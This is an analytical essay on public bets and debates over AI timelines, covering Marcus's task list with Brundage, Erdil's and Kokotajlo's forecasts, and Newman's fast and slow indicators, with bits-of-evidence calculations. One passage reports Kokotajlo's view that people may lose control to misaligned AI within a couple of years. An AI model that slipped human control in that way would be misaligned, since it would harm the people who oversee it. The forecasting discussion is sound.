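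AI won the Olympiad gold in July 2025. Three years after the offer, a reader noted that the benchmark and mathematics items had all been met, but the robot and Tesla items had not. Since two milestones were enough, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 version at the deadline. Barnett seems to have been right about dishes. In September 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), said that no humanoid robot in use was even close to 1% as productive as a person.

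### What the loss did to Barnett's timeline

In December 2022 Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, gave a median of 2047 and a mode of about 2035 for transformative AI. He defined it as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or something comparably important. His median had previously been around 2070, so this was a large change, but he gave several reasons for it and none was the bet itself:

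- Language models turned out to be better at long chains of reasoning than he had expected, which he realised partly from using ChatGPT.
- He had built a forecasting model, and its median was 2037.
- He had thought more about AI speeding up AI research.
- He had underestimated the returns to larger models and how quickly companies might raise their training budgets to $10 billion or more.
- Almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines.
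- He now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, where he had once imagined 20.

A commenter thought this was too small a change. The commenter asked whether Barnett should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, if the bet was meant to test whether it was three to seven years away and he had lost in one year. Barnett answered that it depended on how AI was defined. His median for AI that scored very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transformed human life was still 2047, because regulation, war or other setbacks could long delay the effects of impressive software on the world.

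Barnett has the stronger argument in this exchange. Suppose that short timelines implied a 95% chance of at least two milestones by 2026, and that Barnett's own view implied 50%. A win for Barnett would have provided log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.05), or 3.3 bits, against short timelines, while his loss provided only log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.5), or 0.9 bits, in their favour. Someone who had given the short-timeline view a 10% chance would raise that to about 17% after his loss. AI would probably reach the milestones on the way to AGI, so failure to reach them would have been a bad sign for short timelines, but many slower paths also passed through them.

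### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

Marcus had been trying to arrange a bet on a list of tasks since 2022. That year Elon Musk wrote that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Marcus had drawn up five tests with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and AI would have to pass at least three for Musk to win. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the total to half a million dollars. Musk did not reply.

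In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against this. An investor raised the offer to $10 million, and Marcus put it to Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk ignored that offer too. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus again offered a million dollars and got no response.

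Musk might have won the first bet. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* and related questions gave a 96% chance that AI would complete more than two of the tasks Marcus proposed before 2030. That was the threshold Marcus had offered Musk.

### The bet with Brundage

Brundage did accept. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published their terms on 30 December 2024. They kept four of the five 2022 tests and left out cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on robots. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

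1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
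5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert, without just joining up existing libraries.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement.
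9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement.
10. Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage thought that ordinary adults could do the first four tasks, that the next two needed experts, and that the last four would be hard even for the most capable people alive.

A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. They must judge what is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so AI can pass a task that nobody has tried. A system can be tailored somewhat to a task, but using ten entirely separate systems is not allowed.

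After the mathematician Daniel Litt criticised the proof task, Marcus and Brundage made it easier. AI now needs to translate 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics, using mainly results already in computer libraries, and must get all 20 right. The task is still demanding, because a system with a 95% chance of translating each proof correctly would pass only about 36% of the time if its errors were independent. It would need nearly 97% per proof to have an even chance of passing.

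Readers found other problems with the wording, and the judges will have to settle many like them. One reader asked Marcus and Brundage what would stop someone from picking out one good legal brief from many bad ones. Another noted that 10,000 lines of an operating system are much harder to write than 10,000 lines of an ordinary website. When a third raised films with deliberately unclear endings, Marcus replied that he would accept an answer that set out the considerations on each side.

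### What the odds reveal

If AI does eight or more of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even when his probability p of winning satisfies

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000,

which gives p = 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. If he cared only about the money, he must have thought that he had at least that chance. Marcus would gain on average at any probability below 91%. He could think Brundage had a 5% chance or an 85% chance and still want the bet. Marcus and Brundage added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

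Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner only gets to choose the charity. This doesn't change the break-even point for someone who would have given the money away anyway. Brundage could give his $20,000 to a charity he liked, or he could bet it and direct either $22,000 or nothing. But the promise weakens the inference that he was really 91% confident, because he may have been happy to pay for a public test of his views.

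How much evidence the result will provide depends mostly on Marcus's probability that Brundage would win, which he hasn't given. If it was 10% and Brundage's was 91%, a loss for Brundage would provide log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.091), or 3.3 bits, of evidence in Marcus's favour, almost exactly enough to move an onlooker from even odds to 10 to 1. The bet would then be a far better test than the Olympiad bet, because it would provide an expected 2.6 or 2.7 bits rather than 0.05. If Marcus was less confident, the result would provide much less evidence, particularly if Brundage won.

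| Marcus's probability that AI will do eight tasks | Bits for Marcus if it does not | Bits for Brundage if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Asking Marcus for a percentage would have been easy and would have made the bet more useful. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%.

### How a count behaves

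Suppose Anna gives each of ten tasks an 80% chance of success and Ben gives each 40%. One success provides 1 bit of evidence for Anna's view, but a single task could easily fail even if she is right, so the expected evidence in that case is only about 0.5 bits. If the tasks are independent, this moderate disagreement about each task becomes a large one about the total: Anna gives a 68% chance to eight or more successes, and Ben gives about 1%. A bet on eight or more successes would therefore provide an expected 3.4 bits if Anna is right.

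Scoring the ten tasks separately would provide even more evidence, 4.8 bits, because a threshold treats seven successes the same as none. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, the list would provide no more evidence than one task, about 0.5 bits.

Thresholds can also mislead people about which side of a bet they should be on. Someone who gave each of Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones only a 25% chance might expect to win comfortably by betting that at most one would happen. But with seven independent milestones there is a 56% chance of two or more. A threshold near the top of the list has the opposite effect, and correlation between the tasks can reverse either result:

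| Threshold | Chance of each task | Chance of reaching it if tasks are independent | Chance if all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 7 | 25% | 56% | 25% |
| 8 out of 10 | 70% | 38% | 70% |

Correlation therefore favors the person betting on a high count. The tasks on Brundage's list are surely somewhat correlated. A method that stopped language models from making things up would help with films, obituaries and legal briefs at once, and better reasoning would help with both code and proofs, but it is harder to see how either would produce a Pulitzer-calibre novel.

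That matters because Brundage can miss only two tasks, and three of the ten require work at the level of a major prize. Even if AI does everything else, he needs at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks. To have a 91% chance overall, he would need to be very confident about work that hardly any human can do. If he were certain of the other seven tasks, he would need to give each prize-level task about 55% if the three were independent, and 91% if they all succeeded or failed together. If he gave each of the other seven a 95% chance and all ten were independent, he would need about 73% for each of the three.

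One reader told Marcus he had probably got a good deal, since the prize-level tasks went well beyond what the reader would expect of AGI. Brundage could be right that AI will be able to do nearly all intellectual work by 2027 and still lose because its novels are good but not prize-level. The 3.3 bits would then count against his forecast for this list, but would be weaker evidence about his timeline for AGI.

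### The ten tasks in late 2026

On 2 September 2026, with sixteen months to go, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That has since become harder to maintain. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with Anthropic's models. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the people who maintain Lean and its main library have verified it.

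Translating proofs now looks the closest to done of the ten tasks. It differs from the Riemann result because AI must translate proofs that other people wrote and get 20 out of 20 right at a limited cost. But a system that can help write millions of lines of correct formal mathematics should be able to manage most of that work. Forecasters on Metaculus had already given this kind of translation a 90% chance of happening before 2030.

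The discovery task is much more open to dispute. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the AI for months. If he did, the result fails the condition of little or no human involvement. It is harder to tell whether this objection applies to the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October. Marcus complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that OpenAI had revealed too little about its method. He thought the new system could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean that would not work elsewhere.

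The judges would also have to decide what "paradigm-shifting" means. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, so the importance of the result is hard to question. But Marcus noted that the proof, at about 250,000 pages, had not yet yielded any new technique or concept. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof should give people insight, which they think the AI proofs have failed to do. A panel could reasonably decide that solving such a famous problem was enough, or that a discovery has to change how other people work, and either decision might settle the whole bet.

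AI has shown less sign of prize-level writing. *Hurtling through 2026*, an essay that sets out tests for AI, includes one in which AI must turn a one-paragraph prompt into a work of interactive fiction as good as a particular well-regarded game. According to the essay, AI has clearly not passed this test yet, and a Pulitzer or an Oscar would presumably be harder. If the judges accepted an AI discovery but neither the books nor the screenplays, Brundage would have used both of his allowed misses and would need AI to complete all seven remaining tasks.

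For those seven, Marcus's count may be too low by the standard he agreed to. The judges must consider what a team could achieve on each task with ten person-weeks and $1 million of computing, which must also cover checking the output for invented facts. Marcus complained in September that AI still makes things up. That is a fair objection to ordinary chatbots, but a team with those resources could very likely get AI to answer questions about a new novel.

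### Passing a test without the ability behind it

People choose a task for a list because they think it stands for a broader ability, but AI can pass the task without having that ability. Barnett had taken MATH as a measure of mathematical talent and found that much of it measured routine calculation. A model could score high on APPS with programs that passed the tests but were still wrong. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that even the Olympiad gold mainly showed that AI had become more reliable on problems of easy to medium difficulty. Companies also have a strong incentive to train for any test that becomes well known.

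The usual reply is that both sides agreed to the tasks beforehand. This is a good reason to pay, as Barnett and Besiroglu did, and it stops the loser from inventing a stricter test afterwards. Losing also reflects on the loser's judgement, since choosing a benchmark as a sign of distant progress implies a claim about how hard it is. Barnett accepted that he had been careless. But agreeing to settle a bet with a benchmark doesn't change what the benchmark measures, and he could reasonably conclude that he had learned more about MATH than about the date of AGI.

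Marcus will find it harder to respond that way. He compared the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat by a specialised method that did not generalise to much else. The terms of his bet already address that objection, because they exclude a collection of single-task systems and let the judges consider how general the winning systems are. He and Brundage also agreed in writing that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

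## Ege Erdil's recorded debates, 2023 to 2026

Ege Erdil has debated AI timelines with Matthew Barnett, Ajeya Cotra and, more than once, Daniel Kokotajlo, and he gave dates or probabilities each time. Barnett, his colleague at the research group Epoch AI, had offered to bet against short timelines three years before their debate, but his forecast had since come down and he argued the short-timeline side. Erdil expected AI to take about three times as long as Barnett did to speed up the economy. In 2023, Erdil's median for AI that could do nearly all remote work was in the 2060s. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, and his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over a question that should be answered by the start of 2029.

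### The 2023 dialogue

In a three-hour written discussion in November 2023, Kokotajlo, who was then working at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra's median was 13 years and Erdil's was 40.

Erdil was unsure about the models Cotra and Kokotajlo started from, but he had no rival theory of how AI would develop. Those models estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when somebody will have it. The most important was Tom Davidson's, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. In *AI Timelines*, Erdil gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If it was basically right, he expected to agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If it was badly wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on much longer timescales. He gave one chance in three that automating remote work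 would take more than 75 years, and one in five that it would take more than 175.

About half of Erdil's forecast was therefore close to Cotra's. The other half came from his suspicion that everyone was missing something important, though any particular guess about what it was would probably be wrong. Such a suspicion is hard to bet on because it implies that progress will stall somewhere, but not where or when.

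Erdil expected AI companies to keep using more computing power for another 5 to 10 years, until supplies of chips and other inputs ran short. He thought AI might win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and that in ten years a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year. He expected the industry to be valuable by then, like today's technology industry, but not to transform the economy. Cotra found both this scenario and Kokotajlo's much faster one plausible. She gave a 25% probability to a future at least as fast as Kokotajlo's and 15% to one at least as slow as Erdil's.

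Kokotajlo gave his own fast scenario a probability of about 50%, and Cotra remarked that it was hard to argue about 25% against 50% because the difference was "literally one bit of evidence". She meant that his probability was twice hers. In odds, the gap is slightly larger, about 1.6 bits from 1:3 to 1:1, but her point still holds. Anyone can find a bit or two of evidence in a subject this large, and it is very hard to show that a particular argument is worth exactly that much.

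They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for them, and Erdil thought the same of Cotra's. Kokotajlo answered that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. He would add about three years, whereas he understood the others to be multiplying the whole forecast.

The widest gap was over energy. Kokotajlo's median date for humanity using 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023 was 2031, and Erdil's was 2177. A commenter offered Kokotajlo a bet on energy use in 2027, assuming such growth would have to be well under way by then. Kokotajlo replied that his median for 2027 was the same as the commenter's. He expected AGI around 2027 and the energy boom a few years later, so a disagreement of nearly 150 years had no visible effect on the forecast for 2027.

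### What would have changed Erdil's mind

Erdil and Cotra both doubted that AI would soon get much better at transfer, which means using what it has learned in one area to pick up something quite different. One of the others proposed a test in which an AI is trained on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, then given a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen. Erdil said that if he saw an AI in 2025 play decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice, he would probably move substantially toward the others' view.

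This was a crux for Erdil, but it was a poor way to separate his forecast from Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo didn't think AGI required that kind of transfer. He and Cotra both imagined AI that was excellent at machine-learning engineering because companies had trained it specifically for that, but still worse than people at learning unfamiliar things. If 2025 passed without the demonstration, Kokotajlo would have little reason to change his forecast.

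Kokotajlo and Erdil found a better question over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He asked when AI assistants would be able to replace the engineers he would otherwise need to write and debug the code, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. He reported in a comment on *AI Timelines* that he thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and that Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. They agreed that Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view if it happened within 4 years, and that Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's if it didn't.

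Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil gave percentages. If Kokotajlo's "probably" meant 70% and Erdil gave 15% to the first four years, the expected evidence was about 1 bit, roughly twenty times that of the Olympiad bet. By late 2026 AI agents were doing a lot of this kind of programming, so Kokotajlo looks likely to be proved right about a year before the deadline, though the phrase "most of these ideas" leaves some room for argument.

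### Six stages to AGI

Toward the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a thought experiment in which superintelligent AGI arrived in the third quarter of 2026, about a year earlier than his median. Each of the three then gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 if they had seen events reach each stage of the scenario.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
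| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: a company trains it as a general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and reports suggest it has doubled AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
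| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four stages would have raised everyone's forecast without bringing Kokotajlo and Erdil closer together. Kokotajlo's odds would have risen from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9, and Erdil's from about 1:16 to 3:7, a factor of nearly 7. The gap between their odds would have grown from 4.0 bits at the start to 4.4 at stage 4. The two forecasts meet only at stage 5, when AI automates the research.

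Even that agreement depended on how Erdil read one phrase. Cotra was surprised that he jumped to 95%. He explained that he had taken "basically doing all the work by itself" to mean that AI could do nearly everything involved in running an AI company. If it did only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all.

These percentages describe how each person would revise one forecast. A likelihood ratio would also require knowing how probable each of them had thought the stages were, and they didn't say. One participant warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to judge reliably whether they had happened. Kokotajlo later commented that the world was "roughly at stage 4", a few months behind the scenario. If Erdil agreed with that reading and ignored the delay, his 2023 answers would put him near 30% for AGI by 2027.

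### Revenue and agency in 2025

By early 2025, developments in AI had outpaced Erdil's ten-year picture. A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that AI companies' revenue was tripling each year, so one of them might reach $30 billion in 2026, and that an AI looked likely to win an Olympiad gold in 2025. Erdil accepted that progress had been faster than he expected and reduced his median for automating remote jobs from 40 years to 30.

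Cotra's timelines shortened too, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours. But she had also expected to have an assistant by then that could book flights and reserve restaurants, and she didn't. She thought this was some evidence for longer timelines, but its strength depended on whether someone believed that useful personal assistants had to come well before superintelligence. She said that many people believed this, Kokotajlo hardly did, and she was somewhere in between. Kokotajlo had expected such assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, so he could treat their absence as roughly consistent with his forecast.

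Erdil explained his own change more fully in the conversation with Barnett, which Epoch AI released on 28 March 2025 as *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* They compared their median estimates of how long it would be until economic growth exceeded 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett said 10 to 15. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett's median was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI would produce such growth even if it were as good as people at everything.

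Revenue had influenced Erdil more than anything else. He had expected the leading companies' growth to slow as they got bigger, but OpenAI was on course to earn about $12 billion in 2025, triple the previous year's total. Its internal forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer looked implausible to him. He considered revenue a more objective measure than scores in mathematics or competitive programming, and more relevant, because he cared about when AI would do a large share of the economy's work.

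The same concern kept him from shortening his timeline further. In the transcript, Erdil and Barnett largely agree about what current AI gets wrong. Anthropic's Claude took about 72 hours to find its way out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it could probably have told a human player how to do it. Barnett tried an AI agent on routine computer tasks and found that it got stuck in loops, rereading the same content. Erdil saw these as failures of agency, the ability to carry out a plan, notice that circumstances have changed, and adjust. He saw rapid progress in mathematics but no clear trend in agency to extrapolate.

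He also had a reason to expect agency to be hard for AI. AI needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to go from the level of an ordinary club chess player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use, so he inferred that evolution had never optimised people for chess. People differ much less at everyday planning or handling objects, which suggests that evolution has heavily optimised those abilities and that they will be difficult for AI to match. Barnett broadly accepted this for physical dexterity and suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a reasonable benchmark.

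Barnett and Erdil disagreed about how many obstacles remained. Barnett noted that games, language and mathematics had each yielded to AI within about a decade, so there might be only one or two big problems left. Erdil answered that the computing power used in training had grown about a billionfold over the same decade, a rate that could not continue for long. He argued that the remaining growth might be enough to solve one more big problem, which might not be agency.

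Barnett then asked why, if every development had shortened Erdil's timeline, Erdil didn't "update all the way" and agree with him now. A forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should already have made it. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to conclude that it was biased. Before he had studied AI at all, he might have given 200 years as his median for 30% growth.

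In April, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Barnett's partner in the 2022 bet, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast. According to the description of the episode, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), both men had timelines of 2045 or later and didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. They did expect explosive economic growth eventually, with the economy doubling every year or two.

| Date | Milestone | Erdil's median | The other side |
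|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 40 years, or about 2063 | Cotra 13 years, Kokotajlo 4 years |
| March 2025 | AI can do any remote job | 30 years, or about 2055 | |
| March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years | About 35 years, or 2060 | Barnett 10 to 15 years |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Kokotajlo over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

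The milestones differ, but full automation should be at least as hard as automating remote jobs, so Erdil's forecast for remote jobs has probably moved by more than twenty years since 2023. Most of that change came after his conversation with Barnett. His 2040 median is at the late end of the 10 to 15 years Barnett offered in March 2025, which suggests that Barnett gave him good advice.

### The November 2026 conversation

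Erdil and Kokotajlo had two public discussions planned for the autumn of 2026. The trading firm Jane Street planned to bring them together in October with the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, according to a September announcement in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). The panel was to revisit whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated at a Jane Street event in 2011.

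The second discussion was in late November on Patel's podcast, between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who was by then a researcher at Google DeepMind. In his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) said that he had expected a debate but that his guests "ended up agreeing on a lot more than I expected". He identified their main disagreement as whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

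Both men thought this was not a huge difference. They agreed that even at 20%, society needs a plan for the possibility and doesn't have one, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a global treaty on superintelligence. Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially. They also disagreed about how well very powerful AI would treat people, and about whether the fairly good behaviour of today's systems is much of a guide to that.

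Erdil said his timelines differed from Kokotajlo's because they disagreed about how likely a software-only intelligence explosion was, in which AI improves AI research so much that progress accelerates without more computing hardware. He thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence. He said he differed from Paul Christiano, who had been on the podcast just before, for the same reason. Christiano had been the gradualist in 2021, but five years later Erdil counted him among those who expected faster change than Erdil did.

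Kokotajlo started one step earlier, with the claim that companies were close to fully automating AI research. He thought this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 also possible. He then expected progress to speed up, probably by a lot, and remaining weaknesses, such as AI's need for so much training data, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil objected mainly to this second part of the forecast. If companies automated AI research in 2027 and progress then sped up only slightly, Kokotajlo would have been right about the first part, which he called his main claim, and Erdil would have been right about the second.

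Kokotajlo had also shortened his timeline during the year, though by much less than Erdil. The version of his forecast that Toby Ord discussed in March gave expert-level AI only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028. Patel reports Erdil's new median but not his reasons for it.

### What the start of 2029 could settle

Kokotajlo's exact figure isn't known, so 50% is a cautious choice that makes the gap as small as it could be. If there is no intelligence explosion before 2029, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, or 0.68 bits for Erdil's view. If there is one, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, or 1.32 bits for Kokotajlo's. The expected evidence is

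0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits if Erdil's probability is right, and

0.5 × 1.32 − 0.5 × 0.68 ≈ 0.32 bits if Kokotajlo's is.

Either way, the expected information is about 0.3 bits, roughly six times the 0.05 bits that Christiano and Yudkowsky could expect from the Olympiad bet. An onlooker would need 10 to 12 independent questions this informative to move from even odds to 10 to 1.

The real gap may be larger. Speaking for himself, Erdil gave 10% to 20% for the three years to November 2029. His probability for the shorter period before 2029 should be no higher, so 20% is at the top of his range. Kokotajlo could also be well above 50%.

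| Erdil | Kokotajlo | Bits for Erdil if there is no explosion | Bits for Kokotajlo if there is one | Expected evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 20% | 70% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

A single answer would have provided more evidence in 2023, when Erdil gave 6% to AGI by 2027 and Kokotajlo gave 50%. The expected evidence was then between 0.7 and 1.1 bits, and it has fallen since because their probabilities have moved closer together. But they now have to wait about two years for an answer, compared with up to four in 2023. This makes the dispute more testable in practice, because both men can expect an answer while they are still working on the problem. The new question is also directly about the explosion they disagree over, whereas the old one was about "AGI", a term whose meaning both Erdil and Cotra expected to become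 less clear as AI improved.

A "no" would be the more useful answer. An intelligence explosion would provide 1.3 bits of evidence for Kokotajlo's view, but too late for anyone to need it. If 2029 began without one, an onlooker who started at even odds would move to about 62% for Erdil's view.

### The predictions for 2027

Patel closed by asking both men what they expected in 2027. By his account, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

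Erdil's bold predictions wouldn't separate him from Kokotajlo. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 would almost certainly also expect AI to be able to finish a video game. If Erdil gives the games 75% and Kokotajlo gives them 90%, success would provide only about a quarter of a bit of evidence for Kokotajlo's view. The laundry prediction is even less useful, because Kokotajlo's scenario depends on AI automating research done on computers, which could happen while robots were still slow at folding shirts.

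In 2023, Erdil said that AI quickly learning an unfamiliar type of video game would move him substantially toward Kokotajlo's position. He now expects something similar within about a year while keeping a median of 2040. The two tests differ, since an AI might beat every game on Steam after long practice on thousands of similar ones, whereas the 2023 test required learning a new type within an hour. Still, once Erdil expected AI to be good at games in general, seeing it happen could no longer change his mind much.

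Superintelligence in 2027 would separate the two men's forecasts far more clearly, but its absence would be weaker evidence than Patel's summary suggests. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI research is automated that year at only slightly more than 50%, and he expects superintelligence to come after that. His probability of superintelligence by the end of 2027 should therefore be lower, perhaps 35%. If Erdil's is 5%, reaching the end of 2027 without superintelligence would provide about half a bit of evidence in Erdil's favor.

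Whether AI research will be automated is the better question for 2027. Kokotajlo has given a probability for this, but Erdil hasn't. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil said he didn't expect AI to automate AI research while remaining unable to do the other work of running an AI company. If he still thinks so, his 2040 median for full automation implies a low probability for 2027. If that probability were 10%, against Kokotajlo's 50%, a yes would be 2.3 bits of evidence for Kokotajlo's view and a no would be 0.8 bits for Erdil's. The answer would come a year before the question about an explosion is due to be settled.

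## Fast and slow scenarios compared by their authors

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about a few events that had come up in conversation. In January 2025 Steve Newman, a software engineer with 35 years' experience but none in AI research, looked for such events more systematically. For *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he wrote out slow and fast paths to AGI and compared them, looking for differences that people outside the AI companies could see. Later that year, two groups with opposed views of AI's future looked for near-term disagreements but published a list of things they agreed on.

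### Newman's two paths

Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any jobs that don't exist yet. His slow path is the slowest he could make a good case for, excluding catastrophes and deliberate pauses. On this path, larger models and more training data bring smaller gains than before. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, keep improving, but only on self-contained problems with clear right answers. Most jobs also involve other kinds of work, which limits the benefit. If AI makes someone ten times faster at half of a job and the other half takes as long as before, total output rises to only about 1.8 times its previous level.

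In the slow scenario, companies try to build agents that can pursue a goal on their own for a long time, but most work badly, and commentators are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" after 2030. Better agents need new breakthroughs, which come only every few years. AI roughly doubles the speed of AI research. By 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. Some big companies and job markets have suffered, but the general order of things has not changed drastically.

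The fast path is the fastest Newman could describe "with a straight face". AI companies use machines to generate all the training data they need, so computing power can replace both scarce data and scarce researchers. AI becomes superhuman at self-contained mathematics and programming while still weak elsewhere, including at setting research agendas. Researchers get through what Newman called this "awkward intermediate period" by running a huge number of experiments with AI's help. They find ways for AI to keep learning on the job and to use notes and outside information during long tasks. They also get it to handle messy real-world problems, though Newman admitted he had no clear idea how.

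Agents become really useful in 2026 on this path, but Newman still found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. Getting from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o3 model had taken about two years and one major breakthrough. He thought AGI required several more breakthroughs, so it should take at least twice as long unless researchers were very lucky.

### The indicators

Newman most wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders would be able to tell. He suggested that the public watch other things:

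| Indicator | Sign of the fast path |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | o3 consistently impresses its users, and another major step follows in 2025, possibly with superhuman scores on very hard benchmarks |
| Questions without clear answers | The training methods that worked for mathematics and code work here too |
| Work outside the chat window | AI can draft a marketing campaign after finding what it needs in a company's files |
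| Robustness | AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick |
| Agents | Many people use agents on the open internet or company networks, for tasks that grow to several hours |
| Long tasks | Users give AI longer and longer tasks and find the results worth the wait and the cost |
| Ordinary users | AI fits itself into a workplace as a new employee would |
| Larger models | A bigger model improves on many fronts at once, as GPT-4 did, preferably before the end of 2025 |
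| Data centres | Spending keeps growing geometrically |
| Breakthroughs | At least one a year is as important as reasoning models were |

If AGI was only a few years away, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was further away.

Newman gave no probabilities, but his descriptions of the two paths suggest some rough ones for five of the indicators:

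| Event by the end of 2026 | Chance on the fast path | Chance on the slow path | Bits for the fast path if it happens | Bits for the slow path if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman scores on hard mathematics benchmarks | 90% | 60% | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Data-centre spending keeps growing geometrically | 95% | 70% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| A breakthrough in both 2025 and 2026 | 80% | 11% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
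| Agents in widespread use | 85% | 10% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
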